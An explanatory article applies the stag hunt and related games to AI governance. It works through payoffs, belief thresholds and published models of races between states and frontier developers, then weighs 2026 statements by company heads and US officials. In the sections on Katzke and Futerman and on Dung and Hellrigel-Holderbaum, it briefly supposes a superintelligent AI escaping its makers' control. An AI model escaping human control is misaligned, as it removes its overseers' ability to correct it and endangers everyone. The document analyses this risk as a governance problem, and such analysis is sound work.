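# Assurance games and focal points in AI governance: when holding back becomes individually rational

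## The assurance game

An assurance game, also called a stag hunt, is a situation in which each participant does best by cooperating if the others cooperate, and by not cooperating if the others do not. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have used assurance games to think about arms control, shared grazing land and the founding of political institutions.

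AI governance is the effort to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence through rules, agreements and institutions. The assurance game matters to AI governance because the leading companies compete with each other. A company may believe that the field is moving too fast and still see no point in slowing down alone. If the competition is an assurance game, the company will hold back if it is confident enough that its rivals will too, even if it isn't altruistic and nobody forces it.

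A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. It can hold back by starting its next training run later, keeping a finished model unreleased while staff test it, pausing work above some level of capability, or moving researchers and computing power to safety. All of these are forms of restraint, while racing means developing AI as fast as possible. Pacing is the form of restraint in which capabilities advance no faster than safety work can keep up. Real developers choose among many speeds and keep revising their choice, so a game with only two options is a simplification.

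### Two developers, four payoffs

Take two developers, A and B. Each chooses restraint or racing without knowing what the other has chosen, which makes four possible results. A developer's payoff is a number for how much it likes a result, counting everything it cares about: revenue, reputation, its own estimate of the risk of disaster. By convention the four payoffs have letters, taken from the words reward, temptation, punishment and sucker:

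- R: both developers hold back.
- T: the developer races while the other holds back.
- P: both race.
- S: the developer holds back while the other races.

In the running example, R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0 for both developers. Each cell below gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure that B will hold back, A gets 4 from restraint and 3 from racing, so it holds back. If A is sure that B will race, A gets 0 from restraint and 2 from racing, so it races. B has the same payoffs.

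An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. This game has two equilibria, one where both developers hold back and one where both race. If only one holds back, the outcome is not an equilibrium, since the developer holding back would gain 2 by switching and the one racing would gain 1. Both developers prefer joint restraint, which gives each a payoff of 4, to joint racing, which gives each 2. But once both are racing, neither has a reason to slow down first, because its payoff would drop from 2 to 0. Either choice can therefore be individually rational, meaning that it gives the developer its highest payoff given what it expects the other to do.

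Changing the order of the four payoffs changes the game. A developer's best replies depend on two comparisons. Restraint is the best reply to restraint if R is higher than T, and racing is the best reply to racing if P is higher than S. The table starts from the running example and changes one or two numbers at a time.

| Game | Order of payoffs | R, T, P, S | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
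| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | 4, 3, 2, 0 | Restraint | Racing |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4, 5, 2, 0 | Racing | Racing |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4, 5, −1, 0 | Racing | Restraint |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 1, 3, 2, 0 | Racing | Racing |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | 4, 3, −1, 0 | Restraint | Restraint |

Raising T from 3 to 5 produces the prisoner's dilemma. A solo lead is now worth more than shared caution, so each developer races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 instead of 4. In chicken, a solo lead is still worth more than shared caution, but joint racing is the worst result, perhaps because both developers expect it to end in catastrophe. Each wants to be the one that races, but would back down if it were certain the other would not.

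In deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each developer's best reply is to race whatever the other does. But in deadlock both prefer joint racing to joint restraint, for instance because they think the dangers are small and the benefits of speed are large, so they would not gain from an agreement to hold back. In harmony, restraint is best whatever the other does, as it is for any payoffs with R above T and S above P.

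Two developers that are both racing could be in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or in the worse equilibrium of an assurance game. Their behaviour is the same in all three, so identifying the game requires knowing what each would do if it were sure the other would hold back.

### The belief threshold

Developers are rarely sure of each other. Let p be the probability that A gives to B's restraint. A's expected payoffs, meaning the averages weighted by probability, are then:

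- from restraint: pR + (1 − p)S
- from racing: pT + (1 − p)P

Restraint pays when the first is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S). On the left is the gain from having matched the other's restraint, times the chance of getting it. On the right is the loss from holding back alone, times the chance of suffering it. Solving for the value of p at which the two sides are equal gives the belief threshold, the lowest probability of the other's restraint at which one's own restraint pays:

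p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

In the running example, this threshold is (2 − 0) / ((4 − 3) + (2 − 0)) = 2/3. If A thinks B is 80% likely to hold back, the expected payoff is 3.2 for restraint and 2.8 for racing. At 50%, the expected payoff is 2 for restraint and 2.5 for racing.

So a developer can honestly prefer joint restraint to every other result and still race, with no inconsistency and no bad faith, because it thinks restraint by the other less likely than two in three. A developer that gave both choices of its rival equal odds would race too, and for that reason game theorists call joint racing the risk-dominant equilibrium here. (If each developer chose at random and held back with probability exactly 2/3, neither would gain by changing, so strictly there is a third equilibrium. It is unstable: the slightest shift in either developer's belief tips both towards one of the other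 two.)

The threshold rises with the ratio of what a developer stands to lose by holding back alone to what it stands to gain by matching the other's restraint. Raising S from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. Lowering S to −10, as for a company that would not survive falling behind, raises it to 12/13, or about 92%.

### From hunters to states

The story behind the name comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality Among Men*. Each man in a group hunting a deer knows that he must stay at his post for the hunt to succeed, but if a hare passes within reach, he will chase it without hesitation. Rousseau gave no payoffs, but *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) adds them: 4 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare regardless of what the others do. With these payoffs, T and P are both 3 and the threshold is 3/4.

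Skyrms also allows versions in which the hare hunter does slightly better when the other man hunts stag, because they then don't compete for the hare. The running example is of this kind, since T is above P. He finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where each does worst if he rows alone. He contrasts the stag hunt, where mutual benefit conflicts with personal risk, with the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual benefit conflicts with individual rationality.

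In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) applied the stag hunt to relations between states. He ranks the outcomes for each state as in the table, with cooperation and disarmament first, then being armed while others are disarmed, then an arms race, and last being disarmed while others are armed. All the states share a first choice, but they may fail to reach it because no authority above them can guarantee anyone's behaviour.

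Jervis thought the loss from being exploited (S in the notation above) contributed most to the problem. A hunter who will starve if he does not eat today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does, so the two sides no longer have to choose at the same moment. Jervis lists five things that make cooperation more likely. Larger gains from joint cooperation (R), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (S), smaller gains from exploiting the other (T) and larger losses from joint defection (P) each lower the belief threshold. The fifth, a stronger expectation that the other will cooperate, raises p.

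States face two problems that the hunters do not, and companies face similar ones. The first is that a government that is content today cannot bind its successors, so even a well-founded belief about the other side does not stay reliable for long. The second is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy threatened every country with a coast or colonies. Likewise, a developer that speeds up only to avoid falling behind gives its rivals a reason to speed up.

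Sometimes decision-makers do not consider the better equilibrium. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three cases (Britain builds, Russia builds, both build) and concluded that Britain should build, without listing the case in which neither country builds.

### Enforcement or confidence

The name "assurance" goes back to Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, a paper about how much a society should save for the future. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) describes Sen's two games with many players. In the isolation paradox, a prisoner's dilemma with many players, defecting is better for each player whatever the rest do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. The assurance problem differs in that cooperating is best for a player if every other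 player cooperates. In Sen's version, cooperating is no longer best if even one other player defects, which is a stricter condition than in many real situations with many players.

That difference determines whether an agreement to hold back needs outside enforcement. Suppose two developers make such an agreement and each fully believes the other will comply. In the prisoner's dilemma in the table, each expects 4 from keeping the agreement and 5 from breaking it, so they need an outside party that can punish a breach. In the assurance game, each expects 4 from keeping it and 3 from breaking it, so believing that the other will comply is enough to make each of them comply.

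In practice, one developer may suspect that the other really has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Penalties can then help reassure it that the other will hold back, even though a true assurance player would never incur them. An assurance problem therefore needs less enforcement than a prisoner's dilemma, but it needs none only when the assurance is good enough.

Hammond remarks that a utilitarian, who wants the best total result, should want to turn any isolation paradox into an assurance problem. Repetition can do this, as Skyrms shows with a prisoner's dilemma in which R = 3, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, and each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another. The players choose between two plans for the whole series: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Two players on the second plan expect 7.5 each over the series. Someone who always defects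 against that plan expects 7, and their opponent expects 4. Two constant defectors expect 5 each.

Cooperating is now the better reply to cooperation (7.5 against 7) and defecting the better reply to defection (5 against 4), so this is an assurance game. Its belief threshold happens to be 2/3 again. Skyrms notes that repetition has exchanged one problem of cooperation for another, in which the players still need to trust each other. The exchange also requires a high enough chance of another round; with these payoffs, if that chance is below a half, defecting stays best whatever the other player does. Developers who expect the present round of competition to decide everything would get little help from this argument.

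### Common knowledge

Jervis uses the hunters to give three reasons why someone might expect a rival to give up its own first choice. The other hunter might not understand the situation, he might be unable to control himself when he sees a rabbit, or he might be reliable himself but fear that a third member of the group is not. Voicing any of these fears makes the problem worse, because the others then have more reason to expect the speaker to defect, and so more reason to defect themselves.

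The third reason shows that it is not enough for each player to know what the others want. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Everyone can know something privately without it being common knowledge, and the difference can matter.

Suppose developers A and B both have the payoffs of the running example, and each knows that the other does. But A wrongly believes that B sees a 50% chance that A is a company that would race in any case. A then expects B to put the chance of A's restraint at no more than 50%, which is below the 2/3 threshold, and therefore to race. So A races. If B makes the same mistake about A, both companies race, even though both want joint restraint and each knows that the other wants it.

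A public declaration can remove this kind of doubt, since each company hears it and knows that the other has heard it. But both equilibria remain even when the payoffs are common knowledge. If each company expects the other to race, racing is its best reply, however well they understand each other's wishes. Each company's expectation of what the other will do has to change, and Skyrms observes that game theory based on rational choice, as usually conceived, does not explain how or why hare hunters would change their minds.

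## When the AI race is an assurance game

A developer that cuts corners on safety while its rival holds back is more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms them both. The race can be an assurance game only if the added harm outweighs the added chance of winning. Whether it does depends largely on how much better winning is than losing, how much harm an unsafe winner does to everyone, how far apart the rivals are, and how much speed a developer gains by cutting safety.

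In most of the models, the players are states, usually the United States and China, and the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, and superintelligence would greatly exceed it. The same reasoning applies to companies, though their payoffs differ.

### Safety traded for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents an early model of an AI race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, which gives every team 0. If the winner succeeds, it gets 1 and each other team gets 1 minus its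 "enmity", which runs from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Two teams with full enmity and μ = 1 choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If two teams with full enmity know both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader takes more risks when the other team is close behind.

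Armstrong and colleagues' model is not yet an assurance game, because each situation has only one equilibrium level of safety and the players have no better one to aim for. A team with full enmity also considers disaster no worse than losing to its rival, so if it expects to lose, it has no reason to avoid disaster.

### How bad the catastrophe has to be

Later work drops that limit. In the model of Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a catastrophe can cost far more than winning is worth. Two states each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing, and the result depends on five quantities:

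- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost to each state of a superintelligence that nobody controls. If C = 3, the catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- s is a state's safety level, the probability that it avoids catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses has s = 1, and one that races has s = 0.85, a 15% risk.
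- Δ is the gap in capability between the frontrunner and the laggard.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The lower it is, the more a small advantage decides who wins.

Writing s₁ for a state's own safety level and s₂ for its rival's, its expected payoff is:

Pr(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + Pr(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

C appears in both brackets because an uncontrolled superintelligence harms both states, whichever of them built it.

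If both states race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the rivals are equal. Racing while the other pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ and s is the safety level of a racing state. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, so racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5 and raises the chance of winning against an equal rival from 50% to 82%.

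Comparing the payoffs from pausing and racing gives two limits on C. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice.

- Beside a pausing rival, pausing pays if C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))q / (1 − s) − 1.
- Beside a racing rival, pausing pays if C ≥ sW(exp(B) − 1)q / (1 − s) − 1.

For equal rivals with W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below the lower limit of 1.59, an assurance game between the two limits, and a harmony game above the upper limit of 8.86.

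The belief threshold varies a lot within that range. At C = 2, the payoffs are R = 0.50, T = 0.45, P = 0.13 and S = −0.06, and a state should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 79% likely to pause. At C = 4, the payoffs are R = 0.50, T = 0.20, P = −0.18 and S = −0.31, and the threshold falls to 31%. A state that only just prefers joint restraint needs to be nearly certain that its rival will pause, but it needs less confidence the worse it expects the catastrophe to be.

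Roussel and colleagues call these situations "worlds": Preemption (both race), Trust (the assurance game) and Safe Harmony (both pause). A further world, Subversion, arises only when the rivals are unequal. The frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races, because it fears a catastrophe and has a good chance of winning anyway. The laggard races even if the frontrunner pauses, because it sees a chance to overtake.

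A gap in capability leaves less room for an assurance game. If Δ = 0.1, the frontrunner wins 73% of the time when both states make the same choice, and the game is an assurance game only for C between 2.8 and 4.3. Above that range, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. If C is high enough, the laggard also pauses whatever the frontrunner does. If Δ = 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and no value of C produces an assurance game. Both states race for C below 1.4, they are in Subversion between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause above 3.6.

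The other assumptions matter too. This table applies the two formulas to equal rivals. Each row after the first changes one of the first row's assumptions, and the last row also holds B at 1.5.

| Assumptions | Assurance game if C is between |
| --- | --- |
| W = 1, 15% risk from racing, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 and 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 and 2.2 |
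| 5% risk from racing | 2.9 and 5.2 |
| 5% risk from racing, same gain in speed (B = 1.5) | 6.8 and 32.1 |

A smaller winner's advantage lowers both limits. Joint restraint becomes stable at a lower cost of catastrophe, and so does pausing alone.

The 15% risk is more questionable than the rest. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but in a pool of over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. The estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome in an earlier survey was 31%. These surveys estimate how AI will turn out overall, but the formula requires the risk that a state adds by racing when it could have paused, and it sets the risk after a pause at zero.

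The model also ties speed to risk, since B shrinks when racing becomes safer, which is why the range narrows when the risk drops to 5%. If states could get the original speed for a third of the risk, as in the last row, joint restraint would be stable only once a catastrophe was nearly seven times as bad as winning is good.

"Pausing" in this formula is closer to pacing than to the moratorium in the paper's title. When both states pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence, without any risk. A real moratorium would preserve the status quo, and the lower limit would depend on how much the states value that. If they valued it no more than a safe loss, the lower limit would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7.

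### The argument for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue more directly, in *The Manhattan Trap*, that the race is a trust dilemma, which is another name for an assurance game. In their account, a state would race because it expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. But an AI that powerful could escape its makers' control, and a rival that saw permanent defeat coming might start a war to prevent it. The assumptions that make racing look necessary therefore also make it extremely dangerous, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state does best if neither races. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

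Katzke and Futerman add that their analysis holds even if states prefer joint restraint only slightly. The better equilibrium would still exist, but with R barely above T the belief threshold is close to 1, so a state would have to be almost certain that the other will hold back before it is rational to do the same.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a step-by-step version of the argument. It starts with the payoffs that an advocate of racing would accept and changes them one at a time. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

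| Argument | R | T | P | S | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The advocate's view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Joint racing is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

They cite nuclear instability and less time for safety research as dangers of joint racing. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Many of the dangers also need political answers, such as laws or treaties, which people cannot speed up at will.

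A small lead in AI may not be enough for dominance, because rivals can steal a model, copy its abilities through its public interface, or sabotage the leader's data centres. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could create a larger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI and so fail to dominate anyone. The benefits of cooperation include joint safety research and a lower risk of military escalation.

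With the final payoffs, the belief threshold is 1/3. The table also shows that danger alone does not change the game, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply it only to P. That seems too cautious, since a state that races alone can cause a disaster too. The same argument ought to lower T, which would help their case. The step from 3 to 5 is harder to defend because it assumes that states will manage to cooperate in the ways described, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to estimate how likely that is.

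Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race, but they argue that a state never is certain. As in the security dilemma, a state that races because it expects its rival to race can cause the rival to do so. They add that in 2025 the world was not yet in a race to AGI, since governments were investing little in cutting-edge systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many of the best models were free to download.

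The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the question to whether building superintelligence alone is better than joint restraint. Suppose that nothing happens if neither side builds it, and that a side that builds it alone either wins or causes a catastrophe. Building is then better only if the probability of winning times its benefit exceeds the probability of catastrophe times its harm. If the catastrophe would be 9 times as bad as winning would be good, the risk of catastrophe must be below 10% for building to be better. If it would be 99 times as bad, the risk must be below 1%. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this comparison, because a state that is sure its rival will hold back has no fear of losing. It does affect the belief threshold, which is how confident a state must be in its rival's restraint before holding back becomes its better choice.

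The essay is a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that states can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. A state that holds back therefore cannot retaliate if its rival secretly builds one. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the risk of catastrophe is well above 50%. That figure is right only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. But Ash's point about retaliation still helps explain why S is very low and why states need a great deal of assurance.

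### Racing at an expected loss

Racing plays a larger role in other models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two equal states that choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The first to develop AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. A state that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either state accelerates, both lose c.

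Accelerating alone therefore raises a state's expected share of the prize by g = (0.5 − x)(A − B), at a cost of c. If g is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that g = 2:

- With c = 1, the payoffs are R = 6, T = 7, P = 5 and S = 3, a prisoner's dilemma.
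- With c = 3, they are R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, an assurance game.

The belief threshold in this model is g/c, which is 2/3 here. If the catastrophe were twice as bad as the head start is good, the threshold would be 1/2.

So the report's title describes only one of its two results. The report does predict that incentives will favour acceleration until states can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. In its model, racing is always the best reply to racing, because the second state to accelerate adds nothing to the danger. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a state that pauses while its rival races may still win and so avert the catastrophe, which is why it will pause alone if C is high enough.

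A bleaker result comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are close to deploying AGI, and each compares going first with going second. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- for the leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower: −(1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss to each state from ruin, and I the leader's investment. The expected loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

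With V = 100, π = 0.8, D = 1,000 and I = 10, the leader expects −130 and the follower −200. Each state would rather go first, even though it expects a heavy loss from doing so. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the suicide region. Here it runs from 12.5 to 262.5. It widens as D, the loss from ruin, grows, because a larger D raises the value above which deployment is worthwhile but not the value above which a state wants to be first.

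Tan deliberately omits from the calculation the case in which neither state deploys. Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. The calculation therefore compares only replies to a racing rival, and racing is the best reply to racing in an assurance game too.

Suppose both states could hold back and get 0. A state sure that its rival would hold back would then do the same, since racing alone gets it −130. If each state is equally likely to go first when both race, joint racing is worth −165. Holding back is then the better choice for a state that believes its rival will hold back with a probability above 35/165, or about 21%. With joint restraint possible, racing in the suicide region is the worse equilibrium of an assurance game, and a larger D makes the better one easier to reach.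 The dispute between Tan and the optimists is therefore mostly about whether joint restraint is still available once both sides are racing. Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs.

Tan's model also shows how good intentions can speed up a race. If each state believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability only 0.7, the expected payoff from following becomes −300, and the advantage of going first grows from 70 to 170. In the version with joint restraint, the threshold rises from 21% to about 40%. The more such a state fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to build AGI before a rival it considers less careful. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of several company heads, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

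### Relative gains and doubts about the danger

In all these models, players care about their own payoffs, and a rival's payoff matters only indirectly. In the late 1980s the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states also care about how they do compared with others, since a partner may later become an enemy. In his formula, a state's utility is its own payoff, minus k times the other state's lead if it is behind, or plus k times its own lead if it is ahead.

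Even a modest weight k on being ahead of a rival can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the running example (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), a state that races alone ends up 3 ahead, so T becomes 3 + 3k, which exceeds R once k is above 1/3.

Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, replied that concern for relative gains matters most when there are only two states and much less as their number grows, because two states that refuse to cooperate both fall behind others that do. Cooperation is therefore harder between the United States and China alone than among several frontier developers.

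A shared catastrophe weakens the objection further, because it leaves nobody ahead. Adding Grieco's formula to RAND's model changes the condition for stable joint restraint from c > g to c > g(1 + 2k). With g = 2 and k = 1, the threshold for c rises from 2 to 6. Concern for relative gains therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, but only a player that cares solely about its lead will race regardless of the danger.

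Doubt about the catastrophe is a more serious problem, since players act on the costs they perceive. In the same example, suppose one state believes that c is 3 and the other believes it is 1. The doubter races whatever its rival does, which rules out joint restraint. The worried state would like both to hold back, but if it understands that its rival will race, it races too, because racing gives it an expected 3 and holding back gives it 1. Abraham and colleagues assume that both states assess the risks alike, and they list differing perceptions among the limits of their model.

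A player might also want to race for what it could gain. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that the gains could be as large as the losses, and that for an individual leader, fast progress might mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. The essay's author accepts that the game becomes deadlock if the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing and the risk is very low. A government's payoffs may also differ from its citizens'. Roussel and colleagues note that a ruling party plays its own game, in which the next election can matter more than the long-term danger.

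Accounts of what defection consists of also differ. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth but each side sabotages the other. By contrast, Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is good even for a selfish player, so people who are plainly racing may have misjudged the value of winning.

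### What leaders say about their payoffs

Public statements give some evidence of how the players see the game, but not all of them help distinguish one game from another. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories said that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* interpreted this as a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the signatories' claim shows only that slowing down alone is worse for a company than racing when everyone else races (S < P), which is equally true in an assurance game.

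Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters at the time that pacing was "in everyone's interest". If he meant it, R is above P, which rules out deadlock. But his statement does not show whether OpenAI would hold back if it were sure that everyone else would.

In September 2026, as TheWrap reported, Amodei called for slower improvement in the most capable models, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Amodei also committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators without waiting for rivals to do so, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Those commitments are better evidence of the companies' payoffs than general support for a slowdown is, but a company gives up fairly little by admitting evaluators. The companies also have commercial reasons to sound careful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the analyst Carolina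 Milanesi told TheWrap that investors were paying for its reputation for safety.

The US government described very different payoffs. Asked about the dangers of AI, President Trump said that people were "bringing up things that won't happen", and added: "But whoever wins with AI wins." In Roussel and colleagues' terms, this puts the winner's advantage near 1 and the probability-weighted cost of catastrophe near 0. A player with those beliefs races whatever its rival does. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned that emergency regulation would make the United States "lose the race to China". His remark fits an assurance game more easily, because he expressed fear of holding back alone and did not say what he would want if China held back too.

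Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly take seriously the harm a catastrophe would do. Their evidence is a presidential order on AI safety, an international declaration and the founding of several national safety institutes, all from 2023 and 2024. Trump's remarks are more recent and point the other way. They may be partly bargaining or campaigning, but a rival government will also hear them when it estimates American payoffs. On the public evidence from 2026, the heads of several US-based frontier developers describe something that could be an assurance game, but Trump talks about a race that he wants to win.

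## Racing and pacing under a shared risk of disaster

In the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Abraham and colleagues, each state chooses only once. But developers compete for years, and they can speed up or slow down whenever they learn something about each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study that kind of contest between two firms that care only about profit. They ask when the prospect of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, makes the firms slow down without a government telling them to.

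### Two firms and a moving threshold

At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed rate g below 1, so a racing firm eventually passes it. A firm on the threshold can pace by advancing at speed g.

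Disaster is possible only while the frontier is above the threshold, and it can then happen at any time. The hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives, rises, or at least does not fall, as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A pause does not remove the hazard immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

Each firm earns profit at the rate exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability). Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when their capabilities rise by the same amount. The firms discount future profits at rate r. A disaster permanently sets both firms' profits to zero, and the firms ignore any other harm it does. If they cared about that harm, pacing would be easier to sustain.

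### Three regions

Suppose the firms are level with each other and on the threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) without risk, and their future profits are worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)) times the current rate of profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this risk with the effective hazard λ, the constant hazard that would give joint racing the same value as the actual risk does. Joint racing is then worth 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) times the current rate of profit.

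Joint pacing is worth more than joint racing if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). Below that cutoff, pacing cannot last. No rival can overtake a firm that races forever, so such a firm gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, and it would abandon any arrangement worth less.

Racing stops being stable above a higher cutoff for λ. Suppose a leader on the threshold faces a rival that will always race. If the leader slows to speed g, its profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)α, but it avoids the hazard. Once λ is above (1 − g)α, even a short time on the threshold is worth the slower growth, so racing at full speed is no longer the best reply to racing.

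| Effective hazard λ | What is stable |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but no longer racing |

The middle region exists because a firm loses less by slowing down when its rival slows down too. A firm that slows down alone loses growth in proportion to α. If both slow down, each does the other less damage, and each loses growth only in proportion to α − β. The more each firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range of hazards at which they could end up either pacing or racing.

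### A worked example

With α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard rise in proportion to the distance above the threshold, with a slope that makes the effective hazard 0.9. Because this lies between the cutoffs, joint pacing and joint racing are both stable. Joint pacing is worth 0.4 times the current rate of profit, and joint racing is worth 0.3448 times that rate.

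Suppose that one firm has a small lead. It is at the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is racing to catch up from 0.10. If the leader paces, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. There is no danger until then, but the leader's profit does not grow. If both firms race from then on, the leader's total is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced all along. The short period of safety does not make up for the lost lead, so slowing down is a mistake when the rival never stops racing.

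The same slowdown is worth 0.370 to the leader if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up. Slowing down therefore raises the leader's payoff by about 7% if it succeeds and lowers it by about 1.5% if it fails. The leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will join in. This threshold is low because the leader sees the rival's choice at once and can immediately go back to racing.

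A larger lead makes slowing down less attractive. If the lead in this example were more than about 0.29, the leader would do better to race forever than to slow down at once, even if the rival were certain to pace after catching up. A big lead has the opposite effect in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where the frontrunner will probably win anyway. The race in this example has no finishing line, and a lead earns money only while it lasts.

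### What favours pacing

Three changes make pacing easier to sustain and racing harder: faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and more patience.

Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, but it also shrinks the extra growth that racing brings, and the second effect is stronger. If the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold and the other values stay the same, only racing is stable when g is below 0.1, both racing and pacing are stable when g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and only pacing is stable above that. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises gently enough with distance, racing stays stable however close g comes to 1.

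Patient firms give more weight to the later stages of a race, when the frontier is far above the threshold and the hazard is greatest. This effect disappears if the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold.

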